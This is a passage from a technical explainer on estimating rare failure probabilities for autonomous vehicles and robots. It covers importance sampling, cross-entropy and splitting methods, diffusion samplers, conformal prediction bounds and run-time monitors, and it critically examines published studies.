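In the three-cell world, a car hits a pedestrian if it advances three times in a row, with probability 0.145 each time, so $P$ is 0.00305. Estimating $P$ with a relative error of 10% takes about 32,700 runs, of which about 100 end in a crash. Estimating the probability of any rare failure this accurately takes about 100 observed failures, so a one-in-a-million failure requires about 100 million runs. At 47 seconds per run, the speed of the truck simulation described earlier, one machine would need 149 years.

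Researchers sometimes run a fast simulator many times and count the failures to get a reference value. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports three weeks of intersection simulations on a computer cluster. In the rarest of four scenarios, 707 million runs gave 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million, with a relative error of 3%.

### Making crashes common

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution $q(x)$, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change afterwards. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$:

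$$P = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} p(x) = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $q$, in which a failing run counts as $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ and a safe run counts as zero. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\, \mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

If $q$ makes a crash 40 times as frequent as it should be, each such crash counts as one fortieth.

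Suppose the tester of the three-cell world raises the chance of advancing from 0.145 to 0.5 at each step. One run in eight then ends in a crash, and each crash has the weight $(0.145/0.5)^3 = 0.29^3 = 0.0244$. The expected estimate is $0.125 \times 0.0244 = 0.00305$, which is the true crash probability, so the estimate is unbiased. Its relative error is $\sqrt{0.875/(0.125N)} = \sqrt{7/N}$, which reaches 10% after 700 runs instead of 32,700.

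Raising the chance of advancing to 0.9 would cut this to 37 runs. If the car always advanced, every run would crash with weight 0.00305, and a single run would give the exact answer. That is the ideal sampling distribution, which draws only failures, each as often as it occurs among real failures:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}}{P}.$$

A tester cannot use it directly, because it contains the unknown $P$ and requires knowing in advance which runs fail, but can try to approximate it.

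### A small error bar around a wrong answer

The estimate is unbiased only if $q(x)$ is greater than zero for every failing run possible under $p(x)$. If the sampler leaves out one kind of crash, the estimate treats the probability of that kind as zero. Meeting this condition does not by itself guarantee an accurate estimate.

Suppose the tester blames the detector for most crashes and considers the brakes reliable. The new sampler makes the detector miss the pedestrian half the time, but after a sighting the brakes fail only once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 20. Every crash is still possible:

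| Crash | True probability | How often the sampler produces it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three misses | 0.00100 | 1 run in 8 | 0.008 |
| Two misses, one brake failure | 0.00135 | 1 run in 2,700 | 3.6 |
| One miss, two brake failures | 0.00061 | 1 run in 2.7 million | 1,620 |
| Three brake failures | 0.00009 | 1 run in 8 billion | 729,000 |

If the tester stops after 1,000 runs, there is a 69% chance that no crash in the batch involves a brake failure. The estimate is then near 0.001, about a third of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 8%. If one crash involves a brake failure, the estimate rises to about 0.0046. The high and low results average out over thousands of repetitions, but a tester who runs the test once will probably get a low estimate, and nothing in the data will show that it is low.

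One safeguard is to draw some of the runs, say a tenth, from the original model $p(x)$. No weight can then exceed 10, which limits how much a single crash can dominate the result. But the crashes that the sampler misses remain rare. If the sampler produced no brake failures of its own, this tenth would supply a crash involving one only about once in 4,900 runs.

### How testers find a good sampling distribution

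The cross-entropy method improves the sampler in stages. The tester chooses a family of distributions $q_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, draws a batch of runs, and keeps the most dangerous few per cent, whether or not they ended in failure. The new parameters are those that make the kept runs most probable, counting each run by its weight:

$$\max_\phi \sum_{i \text{ kept}} w(x_i) \log q_\phi(x_i).$$

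The next batch of runs comes from the new sampler and is more dangerous, so the tester can set a stricter threshold. The tester repeats this until enough runs fail.

In 1,000 ordinary runs of the three-cell world, about 21 cars advance at least two cells and only three crash. The tester keeps those 21 runs, in which the car always advances at the first two steps and advances at the third 14.5% of the time. If the sampler's only adjustable number is the chance of advancing at any step, the best fit is $(1 + 1 + 0.145)/3 = 0.715$. With that setting, 37% of runs crash, and about 170 more runs give a relative error of 10%. The total of 1,170 runs is higher than the 700 needed with the guess of 0.5, but nobody could guess the right setting for the hundreds of disturbances in a real simulator.

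The family of distributions can be too simple to represent the failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two random numbers from standard normal distributions. A failure occurs when the first is above 3 or below −3 and the second is above 3, so the failures lie in two separate corners. A single bell-shaped distribution ends up centred either between the corners, where nothing fails, or on one of them. In the second case, the estimate is steady but only half the true probability. The failure probability can be calculated by hand as $0.0027 \times 0.00135$, or 3.6 in a million, but the paper's table gives 35 in a million, about ten times too high.

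Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. The tester defines intermediate levels of danger, estimates the probability of getting from each level to the next, and multiplies the results. In the three-cell world, the levels are the cells, and the probability to be estimated at each stage is 0.145. Runs that reach the second cell become starting points for the next stage, and later stages work the same way. About 1,770 one-step runs per stage, or 5,300 in all, bring the relative error of the product to 10%. Splitting saves more runs when the failure is rarer. For a one-in-a-million failure divided into six stages of one in ten, it takes 32,400 short runs in the ideal case, compared with 100 million full runs without splitting.

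Splitting needs no weights, but it needs a simulator that can save a situation and restart from it. Some versions avoid this by making small random changes to the disturbances of a whole run and simulating it again, which is slow if each run takes a minute. Splitting also needs levels that failures pass through. If the tester measures danger by the distance to the car ahead, the vehicle can hit a child who runs out from behind a van even though the run passed none of the earlier levels.

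*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses staged thresholds to adapt a mixture of sampling distributions, which can cover several separate groups of failures. In numerical examples from general engineering, the method accurately estimated probabilities from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand, and its advantage over two established methods grew as failures became rarer.

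If each simulation takes a lot of computation, the tester can first fit a surrogate, a faster model that approximates the outcome of a run, and use it to choose where to sample. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applies this method to safety testing, and *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) develops it for computationally intensive models in general. As long as the final estimate uses outcomes from the real simulator, a mediocre surrogate increases the number of runs needed but does not bias the result. A surrogate that rules out a region where failures occur is worse, because the tester may never sample there.

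### A chain of missed detections

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) applied these ideas to perception errors in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*. They explain why such errors are hard to sample. If a detector is 99% accurate, processes 20 images per second and must miss an obstacle for a full second to cause a crash, the chance of a crash is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$.

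The researchers began with YOLOv3, an image detector trained on real photographs from the KITTI driving dataset. They used its results on 37,498 labelled obstacles to build a perception error model, a small neural network that predicts how likely the detector is to detect an obstacle, given its type, position, orientation and how much of it is hidden. This model replaced the detector in the CARLA simulator. In each run, the test car follows another car at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind it. The car ahead brakes abruptly, and the test car brakes only while it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A run fails if the gap drops below 2 metres.

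The sampler is another small network, which sets the chance of a detection from the current gap alone. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained it in ten cross-entropy stages of 100 runs each. Because a run's weight is a product of 100 ratios, the weights in a batch can differ so much that only one or two runs affect the training. To reduce these differences, they raised the weights to the power of 0.1 during training and used the true weights only for the final estimate. The trained sampler leaves the chance of detection almost normal at safe distances and lowers it as the cars get close.

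| Sampler | Failures | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | |
| Detection always 50% | 77 of 100 | $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$ | $0.5 \times 10^{-48}$ |
| Detection always 50% | 748 of 1,000 | $4.8 \times 10^{-44}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| Trained sampler | 52 of 100 | $5.0 \times 10^{-15}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-15}$ |

Averaged over ten repetitions, the 50% sampler produced the most crashes and, with 100 runs, had the smallest relative error in the table. But its estimate of the failure probability is about $10^{33}$ times lower than the trained sampler's. It makes the detector fail at random throughout the run, including at distances where a miss is harmless, so its crashes contain dozens of unnecessary misses and are extremely improbable. It almost never produces the more probable crashes, in which the detector misses only at distances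 where a miss matters.

Averaging the weights over all runs, including safe ones, would have exposed this. The average must be one, because the probabilities in $p(x)$ add up to one, but the 50% sampler's weights would average almost zero. This check can't detect a gap with a low probability, since leaving out crashes with a total probability of 0.002 lowers the average by only 0.002.

The trained sampler's estimate cannot be checked against a reference value, because plain simulation would need about $10^{16}$ runs to produce one. The standard error is three quarters of the estimate, so even the first digit is uncertain. Training with two other measures of danger gave $2.0 \times 10^{-15}$ and $6.8 \times 10^{-15}$, which agree at least in order of magnitude.

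The result depends much more on the error model than on the sampling. The model treats the detector's misses as independent once the obstacle's type, position and visibility are known, and it leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. If low sun blinded the detector for the whole approach once in a million runs, the failure probability would be at least one in a million, which is 200 million times the estimate of $5 \times 10^{-15}$. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model omits these conditions and that they assume its probabilities are accurate. The model also has no false detections, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by needless braking. The estimate is useful for comparing samplers, but it shouldn't be read as the crash risk of a car with this detector.

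### Learning from weaker drivers

The methods described so far need a measure of how close a run came to failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents for which the only measure is whether a run failed. One was a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 training runs, fell once in 110,000 runs. Learning to predict its falls would require many examples, and collecting them would take more runs than the training did.

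They trained a neural network on starting conditions and outcomes recorded during the agent's training, when its earlier versions failed more often. Given a starting condition $x$, the network predicts the probability $f(x)$ that the final agent will fail. Overestimating every probability by the same factor does no harm, because only the relative probabilities affect the sampling.

If the tester chooses the starting condition $x$ but the rest of the run is random, the estimate has the lowest variance when starting conditions are sampled in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ and $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from $x$. Suppose two road shapes are equally common, and a car crashes in 1% of runs on the first and 0.01% of runs on the second. The tester should sample the first road ten times as often as the second. Sampling it a hundred times as often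 would give the rare crashes on the second road too much weight in the estimate.

Uesato and colleagues tested this on the humanoid and on a learned driver in TORCS, a racing simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and any collision with a wall is a failure. They counted how many runs gave an estimate within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time:

| Agent | Plain Monte Carlo | Sampling guided by weaker agents |
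|---|---|---|
| Driver | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

They could check this because they also ran the driver five million times and the humanoid 20 million times to find the true values. A sampler that undersampled an important kind of failure would usually have underestimated the probability. No such reference values are available for a car that fails once in 100 million runs.

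The tester has to assume that the final agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues say the method is insufficient if it doesn't. In one humanoid test, the final agent stayed upright from every starting position that had made it fall in training, but still fell from others. As a safeguard, they suggest also running plain Monte Carlo simulation and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only if failures are frequent enough for plain simulation to find.

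Even a factor of three can be enough to choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, plain simulation found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with guided sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with plain simulation. For the driver, though, the estimate covers only walled tracks with no traffic, and the tracks come from a generator rather than from real roads.

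### Is testing really 100,000 times faster?

The best-known result of this kind comes from Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They report that their method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the result. They simulate traffic with a model fitted to recordings of human drivers. At each moment, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a specific dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other vehicles drive normally, so most of the ratios that make up a run's weight are exactly one, and the weights vary less than they would if every vehicle behaved unusually.

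Training such a network is difficult because at most moments in traffic, no vehicle could cause a crash within the next second. The choice of manoeuvre then hardly matters, and including those moments only adds noise. Feng and colleagues drop them and connect the remaining ones, which is why the method is called "dense". In a preliminary experiment, where the network's only task was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

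Feng and colleagues set the reward for a run that ends in a crash to the negative product of two weights, one for the sampler in training and one for the sampler that produced the run. Every other run earns zero. If the network learns only from its own runs, it can raise its reward by avoiding crashes that would have large weights. The estimate is then too low, as happened when they tried it. They therefore collected the training runs with a fixed sampler that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. Crashes that the network itself would rarely produce then kept appearing in the training data and lowered its reward.

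Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulation: three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulation: roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
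| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In simulation, the speed-up is between about 900 and 2,400 times. The figure of 100,000 comes only from the track tests, in which a real car drove among virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model for these tests, because a test with the full model used in simulation would still have taken around 10,000 laps.

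The simulation results are better supported than the track results. For the two-lane highway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and found 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests, or about 37 crashes in total. The weighted results agreed with this rate, but 37 crashes determine it only to within about 27% at 90% confidence, and they provide a much weaker check on each type of crash. There is no such comparison for the track. Twenty-five million laps of a four-kilometre loop would be 100 million kilometres, so that number must have been calculated rather than measured. If the calculation uses the crash rate from the 156 tests, a type of crash missing from those tests would make the estimated rate too low and the speed-up too high.

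The counts also leave out the runs used to train the network. This matters less if one trained network can be used to test several cars, and Feng and colleagues got a speed-up of about 1,000 for a second driving model without retraining. They estimate a planner's crash rate among vehicles that behave like the traffic model, and the weights can't correct that model's errors. On the track, the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so mistakes in detecting them couldn't affect the results.

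### Samplers that learn the shape of failure

Diffusion models are attractive as samplers because they can represent failures that lie in several separate groups. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues trained one on simulated runs in stages, much as in the cross-entropy method, with each run's closeness to failure as an input. They could then set that input to failure to generate failing runs. They tested the model on their two-corner example and on four control systems, including a car at an intersection and a lunar lander.

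For the lander, plain simulation took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, and gave a failure probability of 5.6 in ten million. After training on 100,000 runs, about 67% of the diffusion model's samples failed, compared with 91% for adaptive stress testing. But Delecki and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of real failures that had a generated failure close by, and found that the diffusion model reached 88% and adaptive stress testing 3%. Coverage matters more for estimating a probability, because a sampler that repeats one crash leaves out the probability of all the others.

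*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* used a similar model. In the scenario where 707 million plain runs gave 1,028 collisions, 21% of the model's samples led to a collision, while the cross-entropy method with a bell-shaped sampler found none. In the other three scenarios, the model's failure rate was between 0.5% and 1.6%, and in one of these, only 43% of the real collisions had a generated collision nearby. The study set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable number of failures, so its collision rates are specific to that setting.

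All the failure probabilities in the two studies come from plain simulation, not from the diffusion models. The share of generated runs that fail depends on the sampler, so it does not estimate the system's failure probability. To calculate a weight for each sample, the tester would need $q(x)$, the probability density with which the diffusion model generates it. This density is easier to calculate for a sampler that chooses each disturbance based on the current state, because the density of a whole run is the product of the densities at each step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a sampler of this kind and report more accurate estimates than plain simulation and earlier importance sampling on four systems.

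### Error bars with a guarantee

The usual error bar comes from the spread of the weights in the sample, which is why it was so misleading when the brake failures were missing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. One standard tool for such guarantees is Hoeffding's inequality. If no failing run can have a weight above $b$, then for any margin $t$

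$$\Pr\left(|\hat{P} - P| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2Nt^2}{b^2}\right).$$

For the three-cell sampler that advances half the time, $b$ is 0.0244, and the inequality guarantees a margin of 10% with 95% confidence after 11,800 runs. The usual normal approximation gives 2,700 runs. In plain simulation, a failure always counts as 1, so $b = 1$ and the same guarantee requires nearly 20 million runs.

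Here $b$ is the largest weight that any failing run could have, including runs that never occurred in the test. For the sampler that neglected brake failures, $b$ is 729,000. After 1,000 runs, the inequality gives a margin of about 31,000 either side of the estimate. That margin is useless for a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, but it shows that the tester shouldn't trust the narrow error bar. In a real simulator, $b$ can be hard to find because the tester doesn't know which runs fail. The tester can safely use an upper bound on the weights of all possible runs instead, but it may be too large to help.

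Such a guarantee still assumes that $p(x)$ is correct. If the detector in the three-cell world misses 12% of pedestrians instead of 10%, the chance of advancing is 0.164 per step and the failure probability is 0.00441, which is 45% higher than before and far outside the guaranteed margin. The tester can calculate this without new simulations, because the runs drawn with a chance of 0.5 remain valid and only the weight of each crash changes, from 0.0244 to $(0.164/0.5)^3 = 0.0353$. Repeating the calculation for every miss rate consistent with the detector's test data gives a range of failure probabilities from a single set of runs.

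## Can a policy that relies on learned perception be given a guarantee?

The failure probabilities in the last section depend on an assumed distribution of perception errors. Conformal prediction instead uses recorded errors to compute a bound that holds for the next error with a chosen probability, whatever the distribution. It treats the perception software as a black box, so it also works for neural networks that are too large to analyse.

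### From recorded errors to a bound

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. A tester takes $N$ recordings that played no part in the network's training and measures how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's true position. To get a bound that fails with probability at most $e$, the tester

1. sorts the $N$ errors from smallest to largest,
2. calculates the rank $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-e) \rceil$, rounding up to a whole number,
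3. uses the error at rank $k$ as the bound.

With 99 errors and $e = 0.05$, the rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 metres, the planner assumes the pedestrian will be within 1.4 metres of the predicted position.

This works because the next error, if nothing distinguishes it from the 99 old ones, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the bound. The argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the network doesn't have to be good, since a bad network gets a large bound.

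The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have collected. A single set of 99 may contain few large errors by chance, and about one tester in 20 will get a bound that covers less than 91% of new errors. A tester who wants more confidence in the bound from a single set has to choose a higher rank.

### What a stronger claim costs

The rank cannot be higher than $N$, because there are only $N$ recorded errors. The tester therefore needs at least $1/e - 1$ calibration runs.

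| Claim | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|
| One time step, 5% risk | 19 |
| One time step, 1% risk | 99 |
| 20 time steps, 5% risk in total, split equally | 399 |
| One time step, one-in-a-million risk | 999,999 |

The third row uses the fact that the chance of at least one bound failing is at most the sum of the separate chances, so twenty steps at 0.25% each give at most 5%. With exactly 399 runs, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so one erratic pedestrian can determine it. For a failure chance of one in a million, the bound would be the largest error in a million runs, and a car that kept that far from every pedestrian might never get through a busy junction.

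The tester can avoid splitting the risk by recording only the largest error in each run. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 5% risk over all 20 steps. But predictions are less accurate for later steps, so the largest error usually comes from the last step, and the car would have to keep that same large margin even at the first step. Dividing each step's error by the typical error at that step before taking the largest reduces this problem.

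### Planning around predicted pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built such bounds into a planner and tested it in the CARLA simulator. A car crosses an intersection while four pedestrians walk at random speeds to random destinations, and a neural network predicts their paths. The researchers recorded 2,600 runs and used 1,000 to train the network, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Twice a second, the planner works out a path for the next five seconds that satisfies, at every step,

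$$\|\text{car} - \text{predicted pedestrian}\| \ge \epsilon + C,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the safety distance and $C$ the conformal bound for that step. If the real pedestrian is no more than $C$ from the predicted position, the car stays at least $\epsilon$ away from them. The car follows only the first half second of the path before the planner makes a new one.

The researchers set the risk at 5% per run, and the car broke the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs. They take this as confirming their theorem. The result is consistent with a 5% limit, although a 95% confidence interval for the true rate reaches 5.4%. But the experiment also departs from the theorem in three ways:

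- Each run has 60 steps, but they split the risk over 30, which raises the limit for the whole run to 10%. They explain this by a shortage of calibration data. By the formula, though, 1,199 runs are enough for 60 steps, so their 1,500 would have sufficed, with the largest error as the bound instead of the second largest.
- The bound for a prediction a given time ahead varies with the moment of the prediction, and they used the smallest value.
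- They allowed the planner to break the distance rule, at a penalty, when it could find no path that satisfied it.

The last change matters most for a real car. The theorem assumes that there is always a path that satisfies the rule, so it doesn't cover the case where the bounds are so large that they block every path.

In a second test, with three simulated pedestrians and bounds for 20 steps, the true paths stayed within the bounds in 498 of 500 runs, or 99.6%, compared with a target of 95%. The bounds were wider than necessary because splitting the risk across the steps allows for the worst case, in which the bounds for different steps fail in different runs. In practice, a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is away from the predicted position for several steps in a row, so the failures are concentrated in a few runs.

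### Enlarging every detected obstacle

Conformal prediction can also bound the detector's errors. Dixit, Mei and colleagues tested this in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) on a four-legged robot that crosses a room full of chairs. A pre-trained network draws a box around each chair it detects. For each of 400 simulated rooms, the researchers calculated how much the boxes had to grow to enclose every visible chair from all of 2,000 positions in the room. To cover 85% of new rooms, each side of a box had to move outwards by 0.75 metres. They wanted 99% confidence that their one calibration set gave this coverage, which requires using about the 357th smallest of the 400 values instead of the 341st, which the basic formula would give.

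The researchers count rooms instead of images, so only the rooms have to be exchangeable. If the detector misjudges a chair from every angle, that counts as one bad room, so repeated errors do not undermine the bound as they did the confusion-matrix calculations.

Using the worst position in each room also makes the bound independent of the robot's route. For comparison, the researchers calibrated a second version on the average over positions, which gave an enlargement of only 5 centimetres. With this version, the robot mistook occupied space for free space in 54 of 100 new simulated rooms and hit a chair in 14. With the version calibrated on the worst position, it did neither in any room.

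Boxes that large could easily block the robot's way. But in a room where the bound holds, it holds from every position at once, so each chair lies inside all the enlarged boxes drawn around it. The robot can therefore treat only the overlap of those boxes as occupied, and the overlap shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

Using more of the data for training also leaves less for calibration. When Dixit and colleagues trained the detector further on half of the 400 rooms and calibrated it on the other half, the enlargement fell to 0.64 metres. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, it rose to 0.93 metres, and the robot reached its goal in only 76% of tests.

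The robot was safe in 90% of the 30 real rooms tested, while the version calibrated on averages hit a chair in half of them. Thirty rooms are too few to show that the robot met the 85% target, since the true rate could be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, compared with one to five in calibration, so they were not exchangeable with the simulated rooms and the guarantee did not strictly apply. The worst-position method also requires obstacles that, like the stationary chairs, do not respond to the robot, so it does not cover most of what a car has to avoid.

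### Predicting the chance of staying safe

Some driving networks turn camera images directly into steering commands and produce no list of objects whose positions a tester could bound. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict the chance that a vehicle controlled this way will still be safe a given number of frames later. They tested their predictions on a simulated racing car that has to stay on the track, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small real car that has to stay in its lane.

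A second network makes the prediction from recent images. Its raw probabilities tend to be overconfident, so the researchers adjust them to match observed frequencies. They then sort the predictions into groups of equal size and draw many random samples from each group. For each sample, they compare the average predicted chance of staying safe with the share of cases that did. The conformal rank formula turns these differences into a bound for each group.

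For the racing car, the average bound was 0.09, so a predicted chance of 0.90 means a chance between 0.81 and 0.99. The bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time, and on test data they held 96% of the time for the racing car and the pole, and 98.5% for the small real car.

But the bound applies to the average of a group. In a group with an average of 0.90, nine out of ten situations could be certain to stay safe and the tenth certain to end off the track, and the prediction would not show which kind the car is in. The formal guarantee also covers only further samples from the same recorded data, which add no new driving. The evidence that the bounds hold for new runs comes from the result on the test data.

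### An average over situations

The other guarantees are averages too. Suppose a car's bound on pedestrian positions fails 3% of the time by day and 23% by night, and one trip in ten is at night. The overall failure rate is the guaranteed 5%, but for a car that drives only at night it is 23%. The tester can restore the 5% by calibrating separately for night, given enough recordings made at night. Rain, children, and children in the rain at night would also need separate calibration, and soon each group would have too few recordings. However finely the tester splits the data, the bound is not guaranteed at that rate for any particular encounter with a pedestrian.

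A 5% risk is also very high for driving. A car that crosses ten junctions a day with that limit at each one could break its safety distance every other day on average.

### When the car's caution changes the data

Calibration errors recorded in one city or season may not be exchangeable with errors in another. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives this as the reason for conformal methods that remain valid when conditions change. A car can also cause such a change, because pedestrians react to how it drives. Lindemann and colleagues assume that pedestrians don't react, which they consider approximately true when the car drives conservatively. If the car passes closer because its calibration errors were small, pedestrians may jump aside, and the old errors then no longer reflect how pedestrians behave.

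One reply is to recalibrate after every change. For an invented example, suppose that people walk more predictably when a car gives them more room. If the car keeps an extra margin of $q$ metres, the bound it needs is $2 - 0.5q$ metres. In each round, the car uses the bound measured in the round before:

| Round | Margin used | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
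| 3 | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 4 | 1.5 m | 1.25 m |

The margin settles at 1.33 metres. Binny and Dixit (2025) prove in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that the margin settles whenever a change in it causes a smaller change in the next bound. Here, the change in the bound is 0.5 times the change in the margin. If that ratio were above 1, the margin would swing further each round. In simulations with two and three moving agents, Binny and Dixit report success rates up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal methods.

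Their approach does not ensure safety in every round. In round 3, the car keeps a margin of 1.0 metres when it needs 1.5. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out the same limit of iterative calibration, which shows that the process converges but not that the bound holds after each update.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. They start with a margin that is known to be large enough and reduce it in steps. Before each change of plan, they add an allowance for how pedestrians might respond, so that the new margin $r_{j+1}$ satisfies

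$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta_T \|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|.$$

Here $q_j$ is the bound measured under the old plan $\pi_j$, the last factor is the largest difference between the old and new control commands, and $\beta_T$ is the most a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that difference. If $\beta_T$ is 0.5 metres per m/s² and the new plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the allowance is 0.2 metres.

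The method needs a lot of data. With a 5% risk and 99% confidence in each round's calibration, the formula requires at least 922 runs per round. The method also needs a value for $\beta_T$, which is a harder problem. It assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path, but people make yes-or-no decisions. If the car approaches slightly more slowly, a pedestrian who would have waited may cross instead, which moves their path by several metres. A value of $\beta_T$ large enough to allow for this could make the margin too wide to be useful.

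### Adjusting the policy while it drives

Conformal decision theory dispenses with the calibration set altogether. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the policy a single setting $\lambda$, with higher values for bolder driving, and update it after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the last step went, $\varepsilon$ is the target for the average loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A loss above the target makes the policy more cautious, and a loss below it makes the policy bolder. After $t$ steps, the average loss is at most

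$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

This holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary, so neither new weather nor pedestrians reacting to the car can invalidate it. But it requires a setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ that is "eventually safe", meaning that whenever $\lambda$ stays at or below it for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. If a child runs out two metres ahead of a moving car, there may be no setting cautious enough to help in time.

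However, the bound does not limit the risk at the next moment. Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the car gets dangerously close to someone and 0 otherwise, with a target of one in a thousand. At two decisions per second, the car could come that close seven times an hour and still meet the target. Also, the policy becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method by having a simulated robot navigate through a crowded scene in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the lowest of four learning rates, the robot met this target, averaging 3.3 metres, but still collided with someone. With the other three, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds. An earlier method that adapts the size of the prediction regions took 25 to 27 seconds and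 had collisions at every learning rate tried. These results come from one scene with one start and one goal, and the people in the recording could not react to the robot.

### Proofs and fallback manoeuvres

Formal verification aims for an absolute guarantee rather than a probabilistic one. For a car controlled by a neural network, a verifier starts with a range of states, calculates every command the network could give in those states and then every state those commands could lead to, and repeats this until the end of the run. If none of these states is a collision, no run starting in that range can end in one.

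The car in the braking example is travelling at 15 m/s and is between 30 and 31 metres from a pedestrian. If the reported distance is never wrong by more than one metre, the network's input is between 29 and 32 metres. If the verifier proves that the network brakes at 5.5 m/s² or harder for every input in that range, and keeps doing so as the distance shrinks, the car stops within 28 metres, including the 7.5 metres before the brakes take effect. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which test runs cannot do.

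The assumption about the one-metre error is the weak point. Proving that assumption for a camera would require a mathematical description of every image the road could produce. Mao and colleagues note that verification requires detailed models of the vision system and the vehicle's motion, neither of which their own method needs. A tester could instead get the one-metre bound from conformal prediction, but the result would then hold only as often as the conformal bound does, and under the same assumptions.

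A run-time monitor supports a weaker claim. It checks the system during driving and triggers a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing down, when it detects a problem. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built one for a simulated four-lane highway. A network predicts the distance to the nearest vehicle, and a conformal method keeps adjusting the error bound for that prediction. When the prediction and its bound together indicate danger, the car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one. The researchers trained both policies at speeds of up to 30 m/s and then raised the limit. Each run lasted 40 seconds unless the car crashed earlier.

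| Speed limit | Fast policy alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

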